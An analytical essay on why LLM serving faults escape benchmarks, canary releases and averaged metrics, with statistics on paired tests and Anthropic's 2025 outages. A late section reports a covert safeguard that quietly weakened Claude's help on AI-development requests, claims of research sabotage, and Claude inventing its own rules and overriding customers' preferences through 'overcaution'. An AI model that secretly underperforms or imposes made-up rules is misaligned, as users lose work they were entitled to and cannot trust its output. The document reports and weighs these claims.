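Prediction noise alone can be substantial for the programming work that many Claude users complained about. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. To recognise a one-point drop, a provider needs a standard error of about half a point on the difference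 between average scores. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that takes about 18 full runs before a change and 18 after it.

The rounding differences described earlier add to this variation, sometimes a lot. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs of the same tests at temperature zero.

Tests of AI agents also depend on the machine where the model runs its programs. Anthropic varied that machine's memory and processing power while keeping the Claude model and the tasks the same. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate was six percentage points higher with no resource limits than with strictly enforced ones. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and some from the model being able to use tools that need more resources. On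 227 SWE-bench problems, raising the available memory fivefold added only 1.54 points.

Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though they had not measured the effect formally. They advise scepticism about differences of less than three percentage points between models unless the test setups match. The same caution applies to comparing one model's scores from different weeks. If somebody gives the test machines more memory in the week a serving fault begins, the resulting rise in scores could offset the drop caused by the fault.

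### Comparing answers task by task

A provider can get much more out of the same test by comparing the answers to each task instead of the two averages. Suppose the engineers run 2,000 tasks on the old and new versions of a service, with these invented results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 1,540 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 370 |

The score falls from 80% to 78.5%. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so the drop is about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in eight, and few engineers would stop a release on that evidence.

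But this calculation allows for the possibility that one version happened to get harder tasks, when in fact both had the same ones. The 1,910 tasks on which the versions agree say nothing about which is better. If the new version is just as good as the old one, each of the 90 disagreements should be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The psychologist and statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. Writing *b* for the tasks that turned wrong and *c* for those that turned right, the statistic in its unsquared form is

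$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 3.2$$

A fair coin would give 60 or more heads in 90 tosses only about once in a thousand attempts, so the same answers are now strong evidence of a fault.

Combining paired comparison with repeated runs works better still. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. Comparing single averages requires a difference of 11 points for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing with repeated, averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The method should suit infrastructure testing especially well because both sides run the same weights. Without a fault, the model's chance of solving each task should be nearly the same before and after, so most of the data noise cancels and repetition can reduce what remains.

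In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon developed McNemar's test into a practical method for checking whether faster or cheaper ways of serving a model make it worse. They made the test one-sided, so that it detects only losses, and replaced the approximate formula with exact coin-toss probabilities. They tried it on several open-weight models, using six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total.

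The first four changes tried on Llama 3.1 8B should do no harm: running the test again, using a different serving program, using one GPU instead of eight, and using an older type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but the switches roughly balanced. On the older GPU, 327 answers went from right to wrong and 363 went from wrong to right. The test correctly raised no alarm for any of the four changes.

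The researchers then tested changes that could do harm. When they stored the model's record of the earlier text at 8-bit precision and used the same precision in the calculations that read it, the model missed 1,241 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 1,042 it had previously missed. Its score fell by only 0.79 points, but an equally good model would show a result this lopsided less than once in 50,000 tests. They also reduced the context window of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 128,000 tokens to 32,000. Of their experiments, this is probably the most like a misconfigured server, because the weights did not change. The score fell from 65.6% to 58.6%, and the method clearly flagged the drop.

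The smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues emphasise is 0.3 percentage points, on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. They say their method can confidently attribute such drops to real degradation. That seems too strong, because the result would occur by chance about one time in 40 even without degradation, and they applied three versions of the test to each of 17 model variants in their main experiments. A 5% threshold may be fine for an occasional release decision, but a provider that ran one such test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year.

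Their formula for the test's sensitivity gives a rough idea of what a provider could hope to detect. If the two versions disagree on a share *d* of *N* tasks, the smallest drop that the test catches 95% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, is about

$$3.29\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

| Number of tasks | Paired, 5% disagreement | Paired, 20% disagreement | Separate averages, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
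| 500 | 3.3 points | 6.6 points | 8.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1.6 points | 3.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 25,282 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |

The 20% column matters because models usually answer users with some randomness. Kübler and colleagues found about 20% disagreement when they raised the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from zero to 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Repeated runs help, but engineers have to average the results for each task before comparing versions, because counting ten attempts at one task as ten separate tasks would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

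The figures also come from tests in which Kübler and colleagues applied each change to every request, whereas a production fault may affect very few. A degradation that lowers the score by 0.79 points when it affects every request would lower it by about 0.006 points at the routing fault's initial share of 0.8%, far below anything in the table.

To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks on which the versions are unlikely to disagree. In ten runs of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.3, 5,604 of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions had the same result every time. Dropping those questions kept more than 85% of the disagreements in the two comparisons the researchers checked. This approach works well for finding a slight, general loss of accuracy, but it may miss rare and severe faults. A question that the model always gets right is almost free of noise, so even one wrong answer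 is worth investigating.

### Whether better benchmarks would have been enough

Anthropic might have caught the faults sooner with better benchmarks alone. The company listed more sensitive evaluations first among its fixes, and said it had already developed some that better distinguished working implementations from broken ones. In a later Claude case, in April 2026, a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop. Kübler and colleagues seem to have found a serving bug by accident. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B lost 39 points in vLLM but much less in spot checks with another serving program, so they suspected vLLM.

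Those results all depend on the test running under the conditions that trigger the fault, and better tasks alone would not have changed which server pool or batch size a test used. The corruption fault supports the objection most strongly, since even a simple test for stray characters could have found it, but only on the misconfigured TPU servers. Anthropic also seems to have developed its more sensitive evaluations during the investigation, when it knew better what to look for.

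A "better" evaluation can also mean one without faulty questions. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a meaningful measure of programming ability because of serious design flaws and contamination (tasks that models had already seen in training). These are serious problems for ranking models. For detecting a serving fault, a task that rejects every correct solution mostly just wastes computing time, because it fails both before and after the fault appears and so drops out of a paired comparison. Contamination could do more harm, because a model might still reproduce a memorised solution when the fault would make it fail on a new problem.

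Engineers may take a long time to find the cause of even a large drop on a benchmark. Gu and colleagues describe a bug in vLLM that reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Developers misdiagnosed it for months before they found a mistake in how the software limited the stretch of text that each token could draw on. Accuracy loss was the most common symptom among the errors in the study, at 43.8%, but Gu and colleagues found their cases partly by searching for words such as "accuracy", which must have raised the figure.

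Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect the sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with the load-balancing change made that day. A lower overall score for Sonnet 4 would have confirmed that something was wrong, but it would not have shown whether the cause was the routing, the chips or the sampling code. Separate scores for each server pool and type of chip would have narrowed the search much more.

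## Why canary releases and aggregate metrics let the faults through

Anthropic has not explained why its spot checks and canary releases missed the three faults, so outsiders can only infer the reasons from how canary releases normally work and the few figures the company published.

### What a canary comparison assumes

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the automated system Google used to compare canaries with their controls, which checked hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. The system takes the same measurements from both groups over the same period, and a statistical test gives each pair of measurements a pass or a fail. Typical checks test whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control or returns a significantly higher proportion of errors. If any check fails, the whole release fails. A comparison can use as little as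 about five minutes of data.

Davidovič and Beyer describe canarying as a test of whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, so a fault that already affects both groups equally will pass. A canary release therefore catches a fault only if the fault appears in the canary group before the comparison ends and changes something the engineers are measuring.

The routing fault is the clearest case where these conditions probably failed, because it took two separate changes to make it serious. The affected share rose from 0.8% to its peak of 16% only after engineers changed the load balancing on 29 August. A canary test in early August could not have shown the effect of a change made 24 days later. Testing the load balancing change itself could have revealed the problem, but only if engineers compared answer quality as well as the spread of load. The peak also came two days after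 the change, so a test lasting a few hours might have caught a much smaller effect.

Load-balancing rules are awkward to test on a small group, because sending traffic away from one set of servers changes the load on the others. Engineers can instead change the rule everywhere and compare the service before and after, but Google calls this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in a metric. Anthropic made its load-balancing change on 29 August 2025, the Friday before the Labor Day weekend in the United States, so a before-and-after comparison would have compared a working week with a holiday. Anthropic has not said which method it used, or whether it tested the change on a canary group.

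The other two faults were deployed on consecutive days, 25 and 26 August. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's signals. If the control group for the second deployment included TPU servers that the first had already misconfigured, the control group's answers would also have been worse than normal, and the canary would have looked better by comparison.

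A canary run at a quiet hour is also likely to miss performance defects, which, according to Google, typically appear only under heavy load. The top-k fault was not a performance defect, but it occurred only at certain batch sizes, which depend on traffic, so a canary that never formed batches of those sizes would have passed however long it ran.

Conversations can also spread a fault's effects from the canary group to the control group. Google describes a client whose first request goes to the canary and whose second goes to the control, where the first response changes the content of the second request. This happens routinely with a chatbot, because each new message is sent with the earlier answers. If a canary server writes a faulty function and a control server receives the follow-up, the control server has to continue from faulty code. Its results get worse, and the difference between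 the groups shrinks.

Even a fault that occurs often in the canary group will pass if nobody measures its effect. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to Netflix and Google's open-source release tool Spinnaker, recommends measuring latency, errors and saturation. Google's chapter mentions that engineers might evaluate correctness, but uses response codes and latency for its example service. This is sensible advice for a conventional website. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. But a language model that returns a wrong answer quickly, with a success code, does well on all three of Spinnaker's metrics.

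### How a small affected share dilutes the average

Suppose that Anthropic did compare the quality of answers. The difference would still have been very small at first. If a service normally succeeds on a proportion *p* of requests, and a fault lowers this by *L* on an affected share *f*, the average becomes

$$(1-f)\,p + f\,(p-L) = p - fL$$

When a fault affects a fraction *f* of requests, the average falls by only *f* times the loss on those requests. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were. If, hypothetically, their success rate fell from 80% to 60%, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 percentage points.

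To tell such a drop from chance, engineers need a large number of scored requests in each group. A standard approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(fL)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. Because the share *f* is squared, the test needs only 1/400 as many requests when *f* is 20 times as large.

| Affected share | Drop in average success | Scored requests needed per group |
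|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 980,000 |
| 4% | 0.8 points | about 39,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | about 2,450 |
| 100% | 20 points | fewer than 100 |

A hypothetical service that receives 10 million requests a day and sends 5% of them to a canary would need about two days to collect 980,000 requests through the canary. A five-minute canary would receive about 1,740 requests. The fault would affect about 14 of these and cause about three extra failures, in addition to about 350 that would have happened anyway. Chance alone would typically raise or lower the count of those other failures by about 17.

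Scoring the answers is harder because user requests, unlike benchmark problems, don't come with known solutions. A provider could have another model judge the answers, but it would make mistakes. If it misjudged one in ten correct answers and one in ten incorrect ones, the measured drop would shrink from 0.16 to 0.13 points, and the number of requests needed would rise to about 1.8 million per group.

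Copying the traffic would help somewhat. Google describes a technique called teeing, in which engineers send each request to both versions of a service and discard the canary's response. This would allow the paired comparison that Kübler and colleagues used on benchmarks. At the same error rates and with perfect scoring, the required sample falls from 980,000 to about 150,000 pairs if the two versions disagree on 5% of requests. If they disagree on 20%, which is realistic when sampling is random, the figure is still about 610,000. Teeing also doubles the computation for every copied request, and a copy that goes straight to the canary's servers skips the load balancer, where the routing fault occurred.

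User feedback doesn't require a judge, but users rarely give it. Suppose a canary serves 100,000 requests and users normally give a thumbs-down on 0.5% of them, so the provider expects 500 without a fault. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and doubles the thumbs-down rate on them, the expected number among those 800 requests rises from four to eight, and the total rises from 500 to 504. The standard error of the total is about 22, so the shift is less than one fifth of a standard error, and no reasonable alert would trigger on it. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the total would rise to 580, about 3.6 standard errors above normal, which would be a clear warning.

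These figures suggest that the difficulty of detecting the faults changed over time. In early August, revealing the routing fault in a canary group's overall average would have required scoring an impractical number of requests. By 31 August, a few thousand would probably have been enough, if anyone was still comparing groups. But a canary comparison has normally ended by then, so everyday monitoring has to detect the later growth.

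### Why users noticed more than the averages showed

A fault that causes a drop of only 0.16 points can still affect many users. About 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. When 0.8% of requests are affected, the formula given earlier, $1-(1-f)^n$, puts the chance of at least one bad request at about 8% for someone who sends 10 requests, 33% for 50 and 80% for 200. The heaviest users, who also know the product best, are the most likely to encounter the fault.

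The formula assumes independent requests, and sticky routing can change the result a great deal. Consider a user who sends 50 messages in five conversations of ten. If the load balancer chooses a server at the start of each conversation and keeps to it, the user has five chances of a bad choice instead of 50:

| 50 messages per user, 0.8% affected | Each message routed separately | Each conversation of ten stays on one server |
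|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one bad message | 33% | 3.9% |
| Bad messages per affected user, on average | 1.2 | 10.2 |

Both columns have the same total number of bad messages. Sticky routing spares most users and concentrates the bad messages on the rest, some of whom get a poor answer every time they try to correct the previous one. Real routing probably lay between these extremes, since Anthropic says only that follow-ups were "likely" to reach the same server. The 30% figure could therefore reflect heavy use, the much higher share after 29 August, or both. Outsiders can't separate the two effects without knowing how many messages and conversations each user had.

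Stickiness also means a canary needs more requests to detect a fault. The sample sizes above hold only if requests are independent, but ten messages about the same difficult program tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m*−1)ρ, where *m* is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the factor is 3.7, which raises the required sample from 980,000 requests to about 3.6 million.

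### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It defines a gray failure in conventional cloud services as a case in which at least one user, either a person or another program, observes that a system is unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. Huang, Guo and colleagues call this mismatch "differential observability". They say gray failure was behind most of the cloud incidents they had dealt with, but they give no count.

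One of their examples closely resembles the routing fault. Some virtual machines (simulated computers that Azure rents to customers) had lost much of their network connection, possibly because of a driver bug. Azure's failure detector relied on regular "heartbeat" signals from each machine. These signals went through a local program on the host computer instead of the broken network path, so the detector kept recording the machines as healthy, and recovery began only after a customer reported the problem. An evaluation that goes directly to a server pool can miss a routing fault in the same way, because it bypasses the routing step.

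Huang and colleagues also found that redundancy could make matters worse. Large data centres have many interchangeable switches, which protects them if one stops working completely. But a switch that silently drops a few packets stays in use. If a request fans out to many servers, it will probably cross the bad switch at least once. Their formula for this chance has the same form as the one for a user's exposure. With 20 switches and 100 messages per request, the chance is 1 − (19/20)¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A programmer in a coding session similarly has many chances to meet one bad component.

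Quality faults differ from gray failures in how they progress. In the pattern that Huang and colleagues describe, a minor fault grows into a gray failure and may then bring down the whole system, which is when monitoring finally detects it. Their typical example is a memory leak. A quality fault does not end in such a crash. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests could in principle have risen from 16% to 100% without a single error code, because the wrong servers were still producing answers.

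Their first remedy is to measure several aspects of a system's health instead of only checking whether it is up or down. They note that a provider can't see everything its customers see, so they suggest approximating the customers' view and pooling evidence from many components. The problem persisted, and seven years later Li and Huang (2024) were still presenting case studies from Azure in *Gray Failure*, a conference talk with the same title.

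### Latency as a contrast

Response time is far easier to monitor than quality, because a server can time every request precisely, with little computation and without judging the response. Errors are almost as easy to monitor. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty code change to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also handled some production requests. The change lowered success rates for gpt-4.1-mini for about 20 minutes and increased errors in ChatGPT search for about 35 minutes. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* places the whole episode within a 55-minute window and says that engineers quickly rolled back the change. Anthropic's routing fault also involved traffic on the wrong servers, but the first fix took 30 days.

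Averaging can still hide a latency fault. *LatencyPrism* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitoring system from Alibaba Cloud, explains that generating one answer takes hundreds of steps, so a stall in the middle almost disappears from the average. Suppose a server normally produces 500 tokens at 20 milliseconds each and freezes once for three seconds. The user sees the answer stop partway through, but the average time per token rises only to 26 milliseconds. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, the average across all requests rises from 20 to about 20.05 milliseconds.

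Engineers can, however, change the statistic. If pauses longer than a second are normally very rare, counting them may reveal a fault within a few hundred requests. Du and colleagues point out that a strict fixed limit on response time triggers false alarms whenever someone submits a long text, while a loose one misses slowdowns on short texts. Their system instead estimates how long each piece of work should take and raises an alert when the actual time departs from the estimate. They report an F1 score of 0.98 for separating real anomalies from heavy workloads. (F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, and 1 is perfect.) Engineers have no comparable estimate of how good an answer to a particular user's question should be.

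OpenAI has since automated much of the work that follows a latency alert. *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a system of AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. When a performance alert fires, an agent investigates the slowdown and proposes a fix for an engineer to review. After the fix goes out, another agent checks whether performance has returned to normal. OpenAI says the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months and found the root cause in over 600, roughly a third. These figures alone don't show how many of the rest failed and how many concerned false alarms or duplicates.

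The agents establish when a slowdown began, which requests it affects, and whether a deployment or configuration change could explain it. This procedure would have been useful to Anthropic, which said that it lacked a clear way to connect users' complaints with its recent changes. An agent that compared the complaints with a list of deployments might have pointed to the load-balancing change on 29 August. But the procedure starts from an alert, and the regressions that OpenAI describes are drops in speed and availability. OpenAI doesn't describe any measurement of whether ChatGPT's answers are correct. A fault that shortened answers or made the model stop early could even look like an improvement in response time.

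Availability figures can also hide faults. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors Rate on ChatGPT Agent* (2025) appears on a status page where the company warns that it combines availability across all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that individual customers' experience may vary. A customer who depends on one model in one tier can therefore have serious problems while the published figure barely changes.

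### Splitting metrics by path

The usual remedy for dilution is to calculate a metric separately for each part of the service, as Google's canary example does for the old and new versions. Engineers would have had to divide the traffic again, by server pool and prompt length, to find the routing fault. Every short prompt on the long-context servers was affected. In the invented example, where success falls from 80% to 60%, fewer than 100 scored requests from each pool would reveal the difference. Even at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, a service with 10 million requests a day would misroute 100 prompts in about two minutes.

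The comparison also has to be split by prompt length, because questions about very long documents are probably harder than ordinary ones. Otherwise, comparing the two pools could show a difference when there is no fault, or hide a real fault among the long prompts. Engineers could have tested for this fault more simply, without scoring, by counting the short prompts that arrived at servers meant for long ones and raising an alert if the number was not close to zero. That test is easier to propose in hindsight, because whoever writes it has to suspect that the router might send prompts to the wrong servers.

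Detecting the corruption fault required a different split, by chip type and cloud platform, because it affected only TPU servers for the Claude API. The top-k fault depended on the model, the chip and the batch size. A provider that doesn't know which fault is coming has to cover many combinations. Five models, three chip types, two pools and four ranges of prompt length make 120 groups. Scoring 100 requests from each takes 12,000 judgements, compared with nearly two million for the two groups in the undivided comparison. Adding eight batch-size ranges makes 960 groups, many of them with little or no traffic.

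Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If engineers test 120 groups at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, they should expect six alarms per round, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. A stricter threshold for each group reduces false alarms but requires more scored requests. Google recommends choosing perhaps no more than a dozen metrics for a canary, and warns that operators may ignore or disable a noisy process. If one failed check were enough to stop a release, even a dozen independent checks at the 5% level would stop 46% of harmless releases.

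Google's automated system deals with this partly by learning which failures are normal for a service and ignoring them. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if a team keeps retrying a release with a real fault, the system eventually treats the fault as normal and stops flagging it. The risk would be greater with quality metrics, because a team has good reason to assume that a small drop is noise and try again.

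A provider can limit the number of alarms by splitting metrics only by deliberate differences in configuration, such as server pool and chip type, and leaving finer divisions for investigations. In August 2025, these splits would have isolated the misconfigured TPU servers, and adding prompt length would have isolated the misrouted requests. They would have helped less with the top-k fault, because batches that triggered the bug could run minutes apart from batches that didn't, on the same chip and in the same pool.

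## User reports and the privacy limits on following them up

Complaints from users led Anthropic to the faults of August 2025 after its tests and dashboards had missed them. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*, the company credited feedback "across multiple channels" with helping it identify the problems. To follow up a complaint, engineers have to see the conversation, reproduce the bad answer and find the change that caused it, and in 2025 they had trouble with each of these steps.

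### From a complaint to a cause

A popular service receives complaints all the time. When the routing fault began on 5 August 2025, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the few extra complaints looked like the usual ones. The Decoder notes that users had made similar complaints about Claude in August 2024.

Complaints increased in late August, but many were vague. One Reddit user wrote that Claude had become "significantly dumber" and ignored its own plan, and others wrote that it lied about the changes it had made to their code. Some people suspected Anthropic of throttling the model or serving a quantized version. Others blamed the users, saying their conversations had grown too long or their programs too complicated. Any of these causes would produce much the same complaint, and long conversations or complicated programs would do so even if nothing was wrong with the service.

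The reports also contradicted one another. In the last week of August, someone using Opus 4.1 might get Thai characters in an English answer, someone using Sonnet 4 might get a poor answer from the wrong type of server, and a colleague might notice nothing. Anthropic says the mixture looked like random, inconsistent degradation. Its repairs may have added to the confusion. Opus 4.1 recovered on 28 August, but complaints spiked on the 29th, so anyone judging the repair by total complaints would have thought it had failed.

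Once engineers take a complaint seriously, they need to look at the conversation. Anthropic says its internal privacy and security controls limit "how and when" engineers can do this, particularly when the user has not submitted the conversation as feedback. Pressing "thumbs down" or using the bug-reporting command in Claude Code therefore reports the problem and makes the conversation easier to examine, while a post on Reddit only reports the problem. The postmortem does not explain who can approve access to other conversations, or how many relevant ones the engineers had.

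A provider's promises about training data leave open whether an engineer may read a failed request to repair a server. For example, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (January 2024) stated that the company would not, by default, use data sent through its API to train or improve its models.

Even with the full text, an engineer may be unable to reproduce the bad answer. If each new attempt has a 0.8% chance of reaching the wrong server, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of getting there at least once is

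$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.008)} \approx 373$$

At the peak share of 16%, 18 attempts would be enough, but the engineer would also have to recognise the one poor answer among the others. The top-k fault was harder still because it depended on batch size, which a user's conversation does not show.

The last step is to connect the bad answers to a change. Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to link them to each of its recent changes. When complaints spiked on 29 August, there were at least three possible causes, including the deployments of 25 and 26 August and that day's load-balancing change. The two deployments were the more obvious possibilities because they affected how the model chose its tokens. The load-balancing change had only worsened an older fault, so reversing it would have reduced the complaints without fixing the fault. Public posts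 seldom help find the cause because they rarely identify the server and may appear days after the bad answer.

### GPT-4 and the complaints of 2023

Anthropic could have opened an investigation in early August, when complaints began to rise. But users also complain when nothing is broken, and the arguments over OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 are the best-known example.

That summer, many users became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. Peter Welinder, a vice-president at OpenAI, denied it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*, he suggested that people who use a model more heavily start to notice problems they had missed. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off. If they were right, complaints can rise for weeks while the service stays the same. Willison added that the bigger story might be OpenAI's lack of release notes, which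 left developers building on a platform that changed without documentation.

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 in June. A widely shared academic test seemed to show that it was far worse than the March version at identifying prime numbers. Accuracy fell from about 97% to under 3% (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*), but all 500 numbers in the test were prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it wasn't. On an equal mixture, both would have scored about 50%.

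The same article distinguishes a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its behaviour, meaning what it does with a particular prompt. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows the main training run, can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capability much the same. A user whose carefully written prompts stop working after such a change has good reason to complain, but an engineer who searched the servers for a fault would not find one.

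By December, users were complaining that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and gave incomplete answers, especially when asked for code. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied through the ChatGPT account that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness was not intentional. In a follow-up reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, the company said that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, it was unclear whether performance had fallen at all.

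OpenAI nevertheless treated the symptom as real. In January 2024 it released an updated preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which it said was intended to reduce cases where the model didn't complete a task. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy".

If OpenAI's dates are right, people were complaining in December about a model that hadn't changed for four weeks. The date of a surge in complaints is therefore a poor guide to when a model changed. OpenAI's denial may also have sounded broader than it was, because "We haven't updated the model" could be true even if engineers had changed a routing rule or the sampling code, although OpenAI reported no such change.

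Nagpaul also describes an odder theory from a developer, Rob Lynch, who reported that the model wrote shorter answers when the date in its prompt was in December than when it was in May. Some services put the date in the prompt, as the Llama 3.2 template does. If Lynch was right, the answers could have become shorter without any engineer changing anything.

### Claude Fable 5 and the accusations of sabotage

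With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, users had better grounds for suspecting that poor answers were intentional. The model's system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed a safeguard that would make Claude's help less effective when it detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The intervention would be "not visible to the user", and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a backlash began within hours. By the next day, the company had apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) welcomed this but thought Anthropic should drop such refusals entirely.

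The loud protest started from a paragraph in the system card. The critics quoted by Goldman objected to the policy, and none described noticing a weakened answer themselves. Without the disclosure, a restriction on three requests in 10,000 could have gone unnoticed for a long time. But those requests would have come mostly from AI researchers, who are unusually well placed to spot bad advice about training a model.

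In November 2026, startup founder Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models would try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work and that its mistakes were unintentional (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work*, 2026).

Anthropic denied sabotage but admitted to two deliberate limits on its models. According to the news site Infobae, Arbus acknowledged the hidden restrictions at Fable 5's launch and said that concealing them had been a mistake. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* describes those restrictions as an error that Anthropic quickly corrected, but the system card shows that they were a policy. Arbus also said that Anthropic had limited the AI research ability of a later version, Fable 5.2, which Infobae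 explains was trained to stay close to the level of Opus 5.5.

Some people complained because they had read other people's complaints. A pixel artist who posts as Astropulse wrote that he tested Claude on his own work after seeing posts about sabotage, and found the effect "very very real". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reproduces his post. He compared an image model that Claude had helped him build, after 24,000 training steps, with one built using Google's Gemini Neon, after 4,000. His comparison was more careful than most complaints, but it included only one model built with each assistant, and two assistants can approach the same project differently for many reasons.

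Jake Kozloski, who runs a matchmaking company, asked Neon to check his company's code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models", and Neon reported that it had found some. Wording a request that way makes a positive answer more likely. Similarly, according to El Observador, Cmpnd founder Drew Breunig thinks a model such as Claude will usually apologise when confronted after a disappointing session, whether its choices were good or bad.

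But Kozloski had more evidence than Neon's opinion. He published logs that he said showed Claude inventing an ethical rule and ignoring customers' stated preferences about skin tone. Arbus attributed much of the reported behaviour to "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too rigidly. Anthropic had seen this in both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and in its own internal work. That explanation is consistent with much of Kozloski's account of what happened, but it gives a different cause. Neither the logs nor a statement from the company can settle the question of intent.

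The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* concluded that Anthropic's report had vindicated the users who complained in August 2025. They were right that quality had dropped, but those who suspected deliberate throttling were wrong about the cause if Anthropic's account is accurate.

### How much a surge in complaints reveals

A simple calculation shows what a provider can learn from complaint volume alone. Suppose a serving fault is present in 3 weeks of the year and causes a surge in complaints 80% of the time. In each of the other 49 weeks, there is a 10% chance of a surge for some other reason, such as a new release or a viral post. These numbers are invented. The chance that a given surge indicates a fault is then

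$$\frac{3 \times 0.8}{3 \times 0.8 + 49 \times 0.1} = \frac{2.4}{7.3} \approx 33\%$$

This is much higher than the 6% chance of a fault in a randomly chosen week, so a surge is worth investigating. But two out of three surges would still be false alarms.

Complaint counts are less reliable when complaints prompt other complaints. If each one prompts *r* others on average, and those prompt more in turn, the expected total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original number. With *r* = 0.5, 50 independent complaints a day become an average of 100. In a standard model of such chains, the daily total has a standard deviation of 20, compared with 10 for an average of 100 independent complaints a day. An alarm set at 130 complaints would go off by chance about once a fortnight with the chains, and less than once a year without them.

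Ignoring complaints also does harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that, in the spring of 2026, Anthropic initially implied that users were largely to blame for a decline in Claude Code before acknowledging its own engineering missteps.

The content of complaints can be much more useful than their number. Anthropic says descriptions of specific changes, examples of unexpected behaviour and patterns across different uses helped its engineers isolate the 2025 faults. For example, one English answer with a Thai greeting in the middle is better evidence of a serving fault than many posts saying that Claude seems less intelligent.

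### Ways to investigate without reading everyone's conversations

Reading conversations at random would be inefficient even without privacy controls. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that people send Claude millions of messages a day, far more than any team could review. If 0.8% of conversations were affected, an engineer would have to read 373 randomly chosen ones for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one, and might not recognise it.

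The table compares four alternatives. Its entries are inferences from how the 2025 faults worked.

| Method | Routing fault | Corruption fault | Top-k fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users submit | Show a poor answer but not which server wrote it | Reveal the fault if they contain a stray Thai word | Show a poor answer that engineers may be unable to reproduce |
| Automated checks that report only counts | Find it by counting short prompts on long-context servers | Find it by counting unexpected characters | Find it by counting missing top tokens |
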